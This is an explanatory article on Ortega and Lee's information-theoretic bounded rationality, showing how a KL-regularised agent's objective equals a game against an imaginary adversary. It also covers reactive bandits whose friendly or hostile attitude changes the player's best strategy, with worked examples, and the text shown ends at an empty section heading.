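# Pedro Ortega and Daniel Lee on Bounded Rationality as a Game Against an Adversary, and on Bandits That React to the Player

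## What is a bounded agent in Ortega's theory?

Bounded rationality is the study of how agents choose when they lack the time, memory or computing power to find the best option. Herbert Simon introduced the term in the 1950s when he argued against economists' assumption that people are perfectly rational (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Bounded Rationality*). Pedro A. Ortega and Daniel D. Lee, of the GRASP robotics laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote two papers that place a mathematical model of such an agent in an environment that may help or harm it. In *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, Ortega and Lee (2014) prove that the agent behaves as if an imaginary adversary were altering its payoffs. They presented a first version at a workshop of the NIPS machine-learning conference in 2013 and the full paper at AAAI, a general AI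 conference, the next year. In *Reactive bandits with attitude*, written for the statistics and machine-learning conference AISTATS, Ortega, Kim and Lee (2015) study slot machines that respond to the player's strategy.

Ortega had been working on the theory for some years by then. His 2011 Cambridge doctoral thesis was on resource-bounded agents, and he developed the ideas in a series of papers with Daniel Braun, whose group at the Max Planck Institutes in Tübingen he joined in the summer of 2011. According to Ortega's *Old News*, he began a visit to the information theorist Naftali Tishby in Jerusalem in March 2013 and started at GRASP that August. He later led the Safety Analysis Team at DeepMind, and says he now runs a company called Daios.

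### Expected utility

The standard rule for choice under uncertainty is to choose the policy that maximises expected utility. A policy gives the probability p(x) that the agent takes each action x. Each action has a utility U(x), a number for how desirable it is. If the action's outcome is uncertain, U(x) is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the agent believes each one is. The policy's expected utility is Σ p(x) U(x).

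An average of several rewards cannot exceed the largest of them, so there is always a deterministic best policy, one that gives a single action probability 1. Suppose two actions have rewards of 1 and 0. An agent that takes the first with probability 0.9 gets an average reward of 0.9, and taking it every time raises the average to 1. If two actions tie for best, mixing them gives the same average as always taking one of them.

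Ortega's work starts from two complaints about this rule. The agent may have to evaluate every action to be certain which is best, which is infeasible when the set of actions is very large and unsorted. The rule also compares actions only by their average payoff, so a sure payoff of 0.5 and a coin flip between 1 and 0 count as equally good.

### Free energy

Ortega's replacement puts a price on deliberation. The agent begins with a prior policy p0, the probabilities it would use before any deliberation, and deliberation turns p0 into p. The KL divergence, Σ p(x) log(p(x)/p0(x)), measures how far the policy has moved. It is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows as p piles probability onto actions that were unlikely under p0. Free energy is expected utility minus this divergence, converted into units of utility:

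F(p) = Σ p(x) U(x) − (1/beta) Σ p(x) log(p(x)/p0(x))

The parameter beta is called the agent's inverse temperature, a term from physics. A large beta puts only a small penalty on deliberation, so the agent can move far from its prior, p0, while a beta near zero keeps it very close to p0.

*Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012), published in the Royal Society's Proceedings A in 2013, gives two arguments for the logarithm. One is physical. If a piston compresses the space around a single gas molecule to a fraction p of its original volume at constant temperature T, the work required is −kT ln p, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Halving the volume therefore takes kT ln 2 of work. Setting a coin, a door or a train to one of two positions fixes the same amount of information but takes more energy. The analogy therefore supports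 the logarithmic form but not its scale, which beta has to account for.

The other argument takes as axioms that the cost of narrowing down the possibilities depends only on the probability p of what remains, that the cost rises as p falls, and that a narrowing done in two steps costs the sum of the steps. Narrowing to a probability of a quarter must then cost twice as much as narrowing to a half, and the only functions that satisfy the axioms are of the form −(1/beta) log p.

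The theory's assumption that costs are additive deserves scrutiny. An agent that searches at random for a target of probability p needs 1/p draws on average, but the theory's cost is the logarithm of that number. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) derive the logarithm explicitly in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, the fullest statement of the theory from this period. They also concede that nobody knows exactly how these information costs relate to an algorithm's running time or memory.

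For positive beta, the policy that maximises free energy is

p*(x) = p0(x) exp(beta U(x)) / Z, where Z = Σ p0(x) exp(beta U(x)).

Each action keeps its prior probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its payoff; dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see why this is the optimum, substitute p* into the definition of F and rearrange:

F(p) = (1/beta) log Z − (1/beta) KL(p, p*)

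The first term does not depend on p. The second is a penalty for differing from p*, and it is zero only when p equals p*.

Take the payoffs 1 and 0 again, with equal prior probabilities and beta = 2. The best policy takes the better action with probability 0.881. Its average payoff is 0.881, and subtracting a penalty of 0.164 for moving away from the prior leaves 0.717. Always choosing the better action would give a payoff of 1 but a penalty of 0.347, leaving 0.653. This agent therefore does strictly better by randomising, which can never happen under expected utility. The policy also depends heavily on the prior. If p0 gave the better action a probability of only 0.1, the same agent would choose it just 45% of the time.

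The theory does not supply a correct value for beta or the prior. Its current version, *Bounded-Rationality, Hedging, and Generalization* (Ortega, 2026), still treats every value of beta as legitimate. In that version, the prior is the agent's own average policy across the situations it meets, and the KL divergence is one of several possible penalties.

### Who computes the cost?

Ortega and colleagues reject the idea that an agent calculates free energy before acting to weigh the benefit of more thought against the effort. They argue that this leads to a regress. An agent that maximises utility minus the cost of deliberation, U − C, has only acquired a new utility function. Maximising this function also takes effort, usually more than maximising the old one, and an agent that accounts for this extra effort faces a third problem, and so on.

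In Ortega's theory, a bounded agent does not know about its own costs. It tries to maximise utility alone, runs out of resources at a time it cannot predict, and has to act on whatever it has found. Free energy appears only in an outside observer's description of the agent. The observer records the agent's choices and finds that they look like those of an agent trading utility against information.

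A simple procedure shows that this can be literally true. The agent draws an action at random from p0 and accepts it with probability exp(beta(U(x) − U*)), where U* is the highest payoff available. If it rejects the action, it draws again. It never calculates a KL divergence. In the example with beta = 2, the agent always accepts the action that pays 1 when it draws it, and accepts the action that pays 0 about 13.5% of the time. It stops after 1.76 draws on average, and the accepted action is the better one with probability 0.881, exactly the probability that free energy requires. With a million actions, half paying 1 and half paying 0, the average number of draws would be the same.

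Still, this procedure uses beta in its acceptance test, so it differs from an agent that is simply cut off. Ortega and Braun also consider a cruder searcher that makes a fixed number of draws and keeps the best. With two payoffs, the free-energy policy can match this searcher, which finds the better action in three draws with probability 0.875. The match fails with a third action worth 0.5 and all three equally likely at the start. The free-energy policy multiplies the odds by the same factor for every equal step in payoff. Best-of-three search gives probabilities of 1/27, 7/27 and 19/27, which no single beta can reproduce because the first step multiplies the odds by 7 and the second by about 2.7.

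Their theorem linking the two procedures bounds the gap between them by a quantity that shrinks as the number of draws increases, but in that limit both settle on the best action anyway. The theorem is not very informative about an agent with very few draws. The "as if" claim therefore holds for some kinds of resource limit but not others. Showing that the agent optimises something is not enough to support the claim either, because, as Ortega and Lee point out, one can construct an objective to suit any policy.

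### The certainty equivalent and the sign of beta

The value of free energy at the optimum, (1/beta) log Z, has a second meaning. It is the certainty equivalent of the choice, the sure payoff that the agent would value the same as facing the uncertain situation. Written out, it is (1/beta) log Σ p0(x) exp(beta U(x)), and the formula makes sense for negative beta as well as positive. For the payoffs 1 and 0 with equal priors it gives:

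| Beta | Probability of the payoff 1 | Information term | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.000 | −0.069 | 0.931 |
| 2 | 0.881 | −0.164 | 0.717 |
| near 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| −2 | 0.119 | +0.164 | 0.283 |
| −10 | 0.000 | +0.069 | 0.069 |

As beta goes to plus infinity, the certainty equivalent approaches the maximum payoff. When beta is zero, it equals the average payoff under the prior, and as beta goes to minus infinity, it approaches the minimum payoff. The same formula covers the cases in between.

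The lower half of the table, where beta is negative, cannot describe an agent looking after its own interests. There −1/beta is positive, so the information term adds to F instead of reducing it, and p* becomes the policy that minimizes F. Ortega and Braun call a chooser at the far end of this range "anti-rational". It is more useful to interpret the chooser as an opponent who wants the agent's payoff to be low and who incurs a KL penalty for moving the probabilities away from p0. At beta = −2, the opponent cuts the chance of the payoff 1 from 0.5 to 0.119. The agent's expected payoff is then 0.119, and the opponent's penalty of 0.164 brings the total to 0.283. Forcing the payoff to 0 for certain would incur a penalty of 0.347, which is a worse total for the opponent. Beta here measures how much power the opponent has over the outcome, and its sign shows whether the opponent uses that power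 to raise or lower the agent's payoff.

For small beta, expanding the logarithm gives a handy approximation:

certainty equivalent ≈ mean + (beta/2) × variance

where the mean and variance are those of the payoff under the prior. In the example the mean is 0.5 and the variance 0.25. At beta = 0.2 the approximation gives 0.525, correct to three decimals; at beta = 2 it gives 0.75 against a true value of 0.717. Ortega and Braun, in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011), print the variance term with a minus sign, but that is a slip, since their own text has a negative parameter taking variability away from the expected utility.

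Beta therefore measures the agent's attitude to risk. Consider a gamble whose outcome the agent does not control, so that the beta in the formula belongs to the environment. An agent that assigns the environment a negative beta values the gamble less because of its variance, and prefers a sure 0.5 to a coin flip whose expected utility is also 0.5. With a positive beta, it values the gamble more because of its variance, as if the coin were biased in its favor. With a beta of zero, it considers only expected utility and is indifferent between the two.

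Ortega and colleagues apply the idea to a puzzle that Daniel Ellsberg raised in 1961. Two boxes each hold 100 black and white balls. One is known to be half black, and the mix in the other is unknown. Most people bet on the known box when black wins, and also when white wins. No single set of beliefs about the unknown box can justify both bets. Suppose that a win is worth 1 and that a hostile chooser with beta = −2 sets the unknown mix, starting from a prior in which all 101 possible mixes are equally likely. The unknown box is then worth about 0.42 whichever colour wins, and the known box is worth 0.5. Such distrust explains the bets, but because beta can be chosen freely, the example shows only that the theory can accommodate this behaviour, not that it predicts it.

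The theory already included opponents by 2014. The 2011 paper gives the agent and its environment separate inverse temperatures, or betas. A perfectly rational agent in an environment with negative beta is the risk-averse agent of control theory. As the environment's beta goes to minus infinity, the agent plans for the worst case, as in robust control. In both cases, the opponent appears at a point where something other than the agent makes the move.

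None of this covers the agent's own move. When an agent with positive beta chooses for itself, the formula contains one chooser, which raises the payoff, and no opponent. Yet the agent spreads its bets, as if it had something to guard against. Ortega and Lee described the connection to adversarial environments as "not fully understood". It was still unclear where an adversary could be in a choice the agent makes alone and in its own favour.

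## How does limited deliberation become a game against an adversary?

The agent's objective includes a KL penalty for moving away from the prior policy. Ortega and Lee show that this penalty equals the harm an imaginary adversary would do if it could reduce the agent's payoffs but incurred a penalty of its own for doing so.

### The Legendre-Fenchel transform

The proof uses a standard way to describe a curve by its tangent lines instead of its points. For example, the tangent to f(x) = x² with slope s is the line sx − s²/4, which lies below the curve except where it touches. At x = 3, the tangents with slopes 4, 6 and 8 have heights 8, 9 and 8. The highest of all the tangents there has height 9, which is 3². The highest tangent meets the curve at every other x too, so the tangents are enough to rebuild the curve.

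The Legendre-Fenchel transform records how far below the origin each tangent crosses the vertical axis:

f*(s) = max over x of { sx − f(x) }

For x² this gives s²/4. Applying the transform a second time gives back the original function:

f(x) = max over s of { sx − f*(s) }

Touchette's *Legendre-Fenchel transforms in a nutshell* (2005) explains when applying the transform twice returns the original function. At each point on the curve, there must be a line that touches it there and never rises above it. A convex (bowl-shaped) function has such a line everywhere. If the curve has a hump, the second transform returns a flattened version, the largest convex function that fits underneath. The KL divergence is convex in the policy, so the two transforms return it unchanged.

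The second formula makes the game possible. It turns a fixed number, f(x), into the result of somebody's choice of s.

### From penalty to opponent

In Ortega and Lee's version, the policy p takes the place of x, and a list of costs C, one for each action, takes the place of the slope. Their Lemma 1 states that for positive beta

−(1/beta) Σ p(x) log(p(x)/p0(x)) = min over C of { −Σ p(x) C(x) + Σ p0(x) exp(beta C(x)) } − (1/beta)(log beta + 1)

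Ordinary calculus confirms this one action at a time. Raising C(x) a little lowers the first term in the braces at the rate p(x) and raises the second at the rate beta p0(x) exp(beta C(x)). At the minimum the two rates are equal, which gives the adversary's best reply:

C(x) = (1/beta) log( p(x) / (beta p0(x)) )

With these costs, the first term equals the left-hand side of the lemma plus (1/beta) log beta, and the second equals 1/beta. The constant at the end of the lemma cancels both (1/beta) log beta and 1/beta. The printed proof contains sign errors, but the lemma is correct.

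Theorem 2 follows by substituting the lemma into the free energy. The constant does not depend on the policy, so it can go, and maximising free energy becomes

max over p, min over C of { Σ p(x) [U(x) − C(x)] + Σ p0(x) exp(beta C(x)) }

The agent announces a policy. The adversary then chooses an amount to subtract from each payoff, trying to make the total as low as possible. The second sum is the adversary's penalty, which raises the total and grows exponentially with the amounts subtracted.

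The costs in this form are hard to interpret because log beta depends on the unit of payoff. If the payoffs change from dollars to cents, every cost shifts by a constant on top of the conversion. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, a later paper with Ortega as a co-author, avoid the problem. Their version amounts to adding (1/beta) log beta to each cost. Calling the adjusted cost D(x), the best reply and the penalty become

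D(x) = (1/beta) log( p(x)/p0(x) ), penalty = (1/beta) ( Σ p0(x) exp(beta D(x)) − 1 )

The value of the game now equals the free energy, and the penalty is zero whenever the adversary replies optimally. The adversary doesn't change the payoff of an action that the agent takes as often as it would under its prior. It lowers the payoff of actions the agent takes more often than that and raises the payoff of those it takes less often.

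### The two-action example

The earlier agent, with payoffs of 1 and 0, equal priors and beta = 2, has the optimal policy (0.881, 0.119). The formula in the 2014 paper gives costs of −0.063 and −1.063, as if the adversary raised the agent's payoff whichever action it chose. Adding (1/2) log 2, or 0.347, to each cost gives 0.283 and −0.717. The net payoffs are then 1 − 0.283 and 0 + 0.717, which both equal 0.717.

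The adversary adds 0.717 to the worse action's payoff because this lowers the adversary's penalty by 0.190. The agent takes that action only 11.9% of the time, so its average payoff rises by just 0.085. The adversary also subtracts 0.283 from the better action's payoff, which reduces the agent's average payoff by 0.249 and raises the adversary's penalty by 0.190, offsetting the earlier reduction. Overall, the agent loses 0.164, which is exactly its KL penalty.

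The adversary's best reply to three different policies looks like this:

| Policy | Adjusted costs | Net payoffs of the two actions | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 0.500 |
| 0.881 / 0.119 | 0.283 and −0.717 | 0.717 and 0.717 | 0.717 |
| 1 / 0 | 0.347 and no lower limit | 0.653 and no upper limit | 0.653 |

The deterministic policy in the last row never takes the worse action, so the adversary can promise any subsidy on that action without having to provide it. This lets the adversary charge the full 0.347 on the better action. If the agent takes the worse action even occasionally, it collects the subsidy, so large subsidies hurt the adversary and it has to lower the charge. The uniform policy avoids charges altogether but gives up too much payoff.

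Mixing helps only because the adversary has to set all its costs before the agent draws an action. If it could see the draw first, it would charge 0.347 for whichever action came up and promise unlimited subsidies on the other. The mixed policy would then be worth 0.534, less than the deterministic one, which would still be worth 0.653.

### Indifference and Nash equilibrium

The equal net payoffs in the middle row are no accident. Ortega and Lee's Theorem 4 states that at the solution U(x) − C(x) is the same for every action. Substituting the optimal policy, p0(x) exp(beta U(x))/Z, into the adjusted cost proves it in one line:

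D(x) = (1/beta) log( exp(beta U(x))/Z ) = U(x) − (1/beta) log Z

So U(x) − D(x) = (1/beta) log Z, whatever x is. The common net payoff is the certainty equivalent from the previous section.

The published proof is longer. It reverses the order of play, so that the agent chooses after the adversary. If some action had a lower net payoff than the rest, the agent would never take it. The adversary's best cost for that action would then be minus infinity, which would make the action's net payoff the highest, a contradiction. Ortega and Lee justify reversing the order by "the concavity of the exponential function", but the exponential is convex. The theorem still holds, because the argument needs convexity. The objective is linear in the policy and convex in the costs, so neither player gains from moving second.

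Ortega and Lee connect indifference to the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by deviating alone. In equilibrium, a player who randomizes among several actions must get the same expected payoff from each, or they would drop the worse ones. Here, once the costs are fixed at 0.283 and −0.717, every policy gives the agent 0.717. Only (0.881, 0.119) makes those costs the adversary's best reply, so no other policy forms an equilibrium with them.

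This only partly resembles an ordinary mixed equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, both players randomise, and each leaves the other indifferent between moves. Here the adversary has a single best list of costs, so it does not randomise, and only the agent is indifferent. The agent is indifferent only when its policy is optimal. Brekelmans and colleagues show that any policy with some randomness has a worst-case adversary, but if the policy is suboptimal, the net payoffs are unequal, as in the first row of the table.

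### How literally to take the adversary

In the previous section, an agent with a positive beta was optimistic because it valued a gamble above its mean. Here the same agent seems to expect sabotage because the baseline is what a perfect maximiser would get. The agent values its choice at 0.717, which is more than the 0.5 it would average under its prior but less than the maximiser's 1. The less the agent can deliberate, the more its imaginary opponent can subtract from the better action's payoff. The opponent subtracts only 0.069 at beta = 10, but the amount approaches 0.5 as beta nears zero.

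The derivation requires the agent's beta to be positive. Ortega and Lee define free energy for any real beta, but when beta is negative, log beta is not a real number and the adversary's two rates can never balance. A parallel argument covers negative beta with the roles reversed. The chooser wants the payoff to be low, and the imaginary player adds to the payoffs instead of subtracting from them. At beta = −2, the imaginary player makes both net payoffs 0.283. The imaginary player always opposes the chooser, so it opposes the agent only when the agent is choosing.

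The game covers only a single decision. Ortega and Lee argue that this loses nothing essential, since an agent can choose a complete plan at the start instead of an action at every turn, as John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed for games in 1944. They admit that planning this way hides the order of events and makes the policy more complex. With two actions and two possible observations per turn, a ten-turn problem has 2^1023 deterministic plans. The adversary assigns a penalty to each plan as a whole, so the solution does not show at which turn the adversary would interfere. Brekelmans and colleagues later developed a step-by-step version.

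The theorem is an equivalence between two optimisation problems. It is not evidence that an opponent exists or that the agent believes in one. Free energy is itself only an outside observer's description of the agent, and the adversary is a second description built on it.

Economists reached a similar result from observed choices. Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, study people who maximise expected utility minus a convex cost that depends on their choice probabilities. With an entropy cost, this is the free-energy agent with a uniform prior. They show that such a person can be seen as uncertain about their own utilities and randomising "to guard against moves by a malevolent Nature". They also offer a more ordinary explanation, that people tolerate some errors because avoiding them takes effort.

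Choice frequencies alone cannot distinguish these explanations, because with the entropy cost both predict that the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options stays the same whatever other options are available. Fudenberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people appear to randomise on purpose, which is hard to explain as carelessness. But deliberate hedging is also hard to reconcile with Ortega's agent, which randomises because it was interrupted.

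### Other regularisers

The KL divergence is a regulariser, a term added to an objective that penalises some policies. The same transform yields an adversary for any convex regulariser. Researchers still use this duality to find adversaries, as in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Since every such penalty has an adversary, finding one is not informative unless we also learn what it can do.

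With no regulariser, the adversary cannot change the payoffs, because any nonzero cost carries an infinite penalty. The agent can therefore safely choose the best action every time. Ortega and Lee write this penalty with a delta symbol that elsewhere in their paper takes only the values 1 and 0. With those values, the formula would let the adversary impose any cost, so they must have meant an infinite penalty.

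Their next case is a power function, which covers two penalties common in statistics, ridge (the sum of squares) and lasso (the sum of absolute values). The lasso penalty is the same for every policy, because probabilities are never negative and always sum to 1, so it doesn't affect which policy the agent chooses. The ridge penalty can. Suppose it is (k/2) Σ p(x)², where k sets its strength. The adversary's best reply is to subtract k p(x) from the payoff of each action. With payoffs of 1 and 0 and k = 2, the agent takes the better action 75% of the time, and the adversary subtracts 1.5 and 0.5, which leaves both net payoffs at −0.5. With k = 0.5, the agent takes the better action every time, and the net payoffs are 0.5 and 0.

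So an agent facing an adversary need not randomise, and it need not be indifferent between the actions it takes and those it never takes. Brekelmans and colleagues found the same with other divergences. The KL penalty always produces a mixture because of its logarithm. As an action's probability falls to zero, the amount the adversary adds to that action's reward grows without limit, so eventually the agent does better by taking it sometimes.

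Ortega and Lee's last example is Harry Markowitz's portfolio theory of 1952, in which an investor weighs expected return against variance. Here p(x) is the share of wealth in asset x, and the penalty is (lambda/2) pᵀΣp, where Σ is the matrix of variances and covariances of the returns and lambda is the investor's aversion to risk. To derive the adversary's penalty, maximise Cᵀp − (lambda/2) pᵀΣp over p. The maximum is where C = lambda Σp, or p = (1/lambda) Σ⁻¹C, and substituting this gives

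(1/(2 lambda)) CᵀΣ⁻¹C

The paper prints (lambda/2) CᵀΣC instead, without inverting either the matrix or lambda. This reverses the formula's meaning. Take two uncorrelated assets with variances of 0.04 and 0.01, and let lambda be 2. Under the correct formula, the adversary's penalty for cutting an asset's return by 0.02 is 0.0025 for the riskier asset and 0.01 for the safer one. The adversary can therefore reduce the returns of risky assets more easily, and cannot change a riskless return at all, which is why a cautious investor holds less of the risky assets. Under the printed formula, the penalty would be four times as large for the riskier asset as for the safer one, and a more risk-averse investor would face a weaker adversary.

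### Does randomising protect the agent?

Ortega and Lee suggest that, because the two forms are equivalent, one can solve a planning problem as either a regularised optimisation or a game, whichever is easier. They also conclude more broadly that agents which randomise are expressing their information limitations by "protecting themselves from undesired outcomes".

In the two-action example, if nobody interferes with the payoffs, the optimal policy earns 0.881, which is 0.119 less than the deterministic policy's 1. Its worst-case value is 0.717, a gain of 0.064 over the deterministic policy's 0.653. Whether the gain justifies the loss depends on how far the agent can trust its payoffs. That level of trust is an assumption of the theorem, set through beta and the prior.

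Randomising also protects the agent only against an adversary that has to make one action more attractive in order to hurt another, and not when all the agent's options get worse together. If an adversary ignored its penalty and took 1 off both payoffs, the deterministic policy would earn 0 and the mixed policy −0.119. The mixed policy's value in the game would still be 3.08, because that value includes the adversary's penalty of 3.19, which the agent never actually receives.

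Not every agent that randomises has limited information. A player with unlimited computing power would still mix its moves in rock-paper-scissors, because its opponent is real. Ortega and Lee leave the question of when stochastic policies arise to future work.

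## What should a player do when the bandit reacts to its strategy?

Ortega and Lee's adversary exists only in the mathematics. In *Reactive bandits with attitude*, Ortega and colleagues make a similar opponent part of the player's environment, where it may hurt, help or ignore the player, and work out how the player should respond.

### Bandits and regret

In a bandit problem, named after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit", a player repeatedly chooses among several arms with unknown rewards. On each round the player pulls one arm and sees only that arm's reward, so it has to divide its pulls between learning about the arms and using what it has already learned.

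In the version that the statistician Herbert Robbins studied in 1952, each arm's rewards come from a fixed probability distribution. The usual measure of performance is regret, which Bubeck (2017) defines in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* as the gap between the player's total reward and the most it could have expected if it had known every distribution. If the best arm's average reward is 0.6 and the player collects 540 over 1,000 rounds, its regret is 60. UCB1, a standard algorithm from 2002, keeps regret low by adding a bonus to each arm's average reward so far and pulling the arm with the highest total. Rarely tried arms get a larger bonus, so UCB1 goes back to them now and then.

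In an adversarial bandit, an opponent sets the rewards however it likes. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) distinguishes opponents that don't react to the player, such as the weather for a forecaster, from adaptive ones, such as competitors in the stock market. Ordinary regret can be very misleading when the opponent adapts. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, describe an opponent that reacts only to the player's first pull. If that pull is arm 1, the player loses 1 on every later round whatever it does. Otherwise, the player never loses anything. A player that chooses its first arm by tossing a coin loses about 500 on average over 1,000 rounds. Its ordinary regret is still zero, because ordinary regret holds the opponent's reactions fixed, so no other arm would have done better.

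Arora and colleagues propose policy regret instead, which compares the player's loss with what it would have lost if it had played differently and the opponent had reacted to those different choices. Here the policy regret is about 500, since starting with arm 2 would have led to no loss. They prove that no algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against every adaptive opponent. An algorithm can guarantee it if the opponent remembers only a limited number of past pulls, because the player can repeat each arm for long enough to see how the opponent responds.

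Ortega's bandit differs from these opponents because it can be friendly, and because it responds to the player's strategy, meaning the probabilities with which the player is about to choose each action. The "reactive adversaries" in *Chasing Ghosts* (2014), for example, set each reward according to the player's current and recent actions.

### Friendly and hostile bandits

Ortega and Legg (2018), in *Modeling Friends and Foes*, give a simple example of what this means. Shane Legg is a co-founder of DeepMind, where Ortega was then working. On each round a bandit places a reward of 1 behind one of two arms, and the player gets it if it pulls that arm. Before reacting to anything, the bandit places the reward behind arm 1 with probability 0.4 and arm 2 with probability 0.6. It then adjusts these probabilities to the player's strategy:

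new probability of arm k ∝ old probability of arm k × exp(beta × probability that the player pulls arm k)

This is the bounded agent's formula with the bandit as the chooser. Beta is the bandit's inverse temperature and expresses its attitude. A positive value moves the reward towards the arm the player is likely to pull, and a negative value moves it away.

Suppose one player tosses a fair coin on every round, while another pulls arm 1 for 500 rounds and then arm 2 for 500 rounds. Each uses both arms equally often. The formula gives these average rewards:

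| Bandit's beta | Certain to pull arm 1 | Certain to pull arm 2 | Predictable player overall | Coin-tosser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| −2 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.50 |

The coin-tosser gives the bandit nothing to react to, so it averages 0.5 against all four bandits. This protects it well against the hostile ones, but it does worse than it could against the friendly one, where a player that always pulled arm 2 would average 0.80. A player can also do slightly better than an even split against a hostile bandit. When the bandit's beta is −1, pulling arm 2 on 60% of turns averages 0.51, because the bandit's initial preference for that arm slightly outweighs its reaction.

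### Gaussian arms

In the 2015 paper, the rewards follow Gaussian distributions (bell curves), and a single attitude parameter controls how the bandit changes them. Ortega and Legg say they adapted their definition of friends and foes directly from this model. Applying their 2018 objective to Gaussian arms gives a reconstruction of the model, though its details may differ from the original.

The player commits to a policy that pulls arm k with probability p(k). If the bandit did not react, that arm's reward r would have mean μ(k) and variance σ²(k), independently of the other arms. The bandit sees the policy but not which arm the player pulls. A friendly bandit then changes the reward distributions to maximise the free energy of the player's reward, and a hostile one to minimise it. The original distributions serve as the prior.

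As before, the solution multiplies the original probability of each set of rewards by exp(beta Σ p(k) r(k)). For a single arm, the exponent of the new distribution is

−(r − μ)²/(2σ²) + beta p r

Completing the square turns this into −(r − μ − beta p σ²)²/(2σ²) plus a constant, so the new distribution is the old bell curve shifted by beta p σ². The bandit shifts an arm's rewards further if the player pulls that arm more often. It also shifts more variable rewards further, because shifting a bell curve by a distance d produces a KL divergence of d²/(2σ²), which is smaller for a wider curve.

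Substituting the shifted means into the free energy gives the value of a policy to the player:

V(p) = Σ p(k) μ(k) + (beta/2) Σ p(k)² σ²(k)

When the bandit's beta is negative, the player's problem is the same as Markowitz's portfolio problem for uncorrelated assets, with −beta as the investor's aversion to risk. The bandit shifts the rewards by the same amounts that the imaginary adversary would subtract from the assets' returns. The player spreads its pulls because the bandit really will lower the rewards, rather than from a dislike of variance like the investor's.

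For example, take two arms with means 0.2 and −0.2 and standard deviations 1 and 2. Against an indifferent bandit, the player should always pull the first arm. The optimal strategy changes with the bandit's attitude:

| Bandit's beta | Optimal probability of the first arm | First arm's mean after the shift | Second arm's mean after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.84 | −1.48 | −1.48 |
| −1 | 0.88 | −0.68 | −0.68 |
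| −0.4 | 1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 3.8 |

When beta is below −0.4, the player mixes so that the two arms have the same mean after the shift, as the indifference property requires. As beta goes to minus infinity, the probability of the first arm tends to 0.8. In this limit the original means no longer matter, and the player pulls the first arm four times as often as the second because the first arm's variance is a quarter of the second's. Ortega and colleagues show that the optimal strategy in this limit is the Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum, "semi-infinite" game, in which the player chooses among finitely many arms and the bandit among infinitely many possible rewards.

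Between −0.4 and about 0.27, the player always pulls the first arm, so a slightly hostile bandit isn't worth hedging against. Above 0.27, the player always pulls the second arm, even though it started with the lower mean, because a friendly bandit can raise that arm's rewards four times as far as the first arm's. Mixing never helps here, because a player that split its pulls evenly would halve the shift on each arm and collect each smaller shift only half the time.

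The exact thresholds depend on what the player is trying to maximise. The 2015 abstract describes it as maximising expected return. Taken literally, this leaves out the KL term, since only the bandit incurs that penalty, and the factor beta/2 in V becomes beta. The thresholds then halve, to −0.2 and about 0.13, and at beta = −2 the player pulls the first arm 82% of the time instead of 84%. The pattern is the same, but the arms no longer have equal means at the optimum. Neither side gains from moving second when the KL term is included, but without it the player can take advantage of the bandit moving second, which in this example raises the average reward only from −1.480 to −1.476.

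Ortega and Legg reproduced the pattern with four arms. The arms' means rose evenly from −0.2 to 0.2 while their standard deviations fell from 2 to 1, so the arm with the highest mean was also the least variable. The rewards were truncated, discretised Gaussians. The agent had an inverse temperature of 30, which made it nearly a perfect maximiser, and the bandit's ranged from −3 to 3. When the bandit's inverse temperature was near zero, the agent mostly pulled the arm with the highest mean. It spread its pulls across several arms when the bandit was hostile, and switched to more variable arms as the bandit became friendlier. By the formula for V, a perfect maximiser facing a bandit with beta = −3 would pull the least variable arm about 50% of the time and the most variable about 9%.

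### Other one-shot games

The bandit and the player do not have to be different kinds of chooser. Ortega and Legg give each side a prior policy and an inverse temperature, and combine them in one objective:

J = expected payoff − (1/alpha) KL(agent's policy, agent's prior) − (1/beta) KL(environment's policy, environment's prior)

Alpha is the agent's inverse temperature and beta is the environment's. Each side's best reply follows the usual exponential formula, and Ortega and Legg prove that an equilibrium always exists. To find one, they move both policies towards their best replies in small steps, because ordinary gradient methods were unreliable when either inverse temperature was close to zero.

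Ortega and Lee tried this on a small classification problem. An agent chose among 625 simple classifiers to sort 25 points into two classes, and the environment chose which labels were correct. With the agent's classifier fixed, a slightly hostile environment (beta = −0.1) shifted points of one class towards the agent's decision boundary. At beta = −1 it flipped the labels, which came close to maximising the agent's errors. When the agent could respond, it randomised slightly among classifiers, which kept the environment from flipping all the labels. With a friendly environment, both sides settled on a sharp boundary and agreed on nearly every point.

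An equilibrium with a friendly environment need not be a good one, though. In the two-armed example with beta = 1, suppose the player always pulls arm 1. The bandit then puts the reward there 64% of the time, so arm 1 is the better arm as long as the bandit is reacting to that strategy. Always pulling arm 2 would give an average reward of 0.80, but the player would have to change its whole strategy to find that out, because occasional pulls of arm 2 would succeed only about 36% of the time.

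This is a general difficulty for algorithms that learn the value of each action separately. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) study environments whose rewards depend on the agent's policy. They prove that value-based learners can converge only to "ratifiable" policies, which take only actions that are optimal given the policy itself. Always pulling arm 1 is ratifiable, even though it is a poor choice. Such learners may also fail to converge to any policy.

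### Learning the attitude

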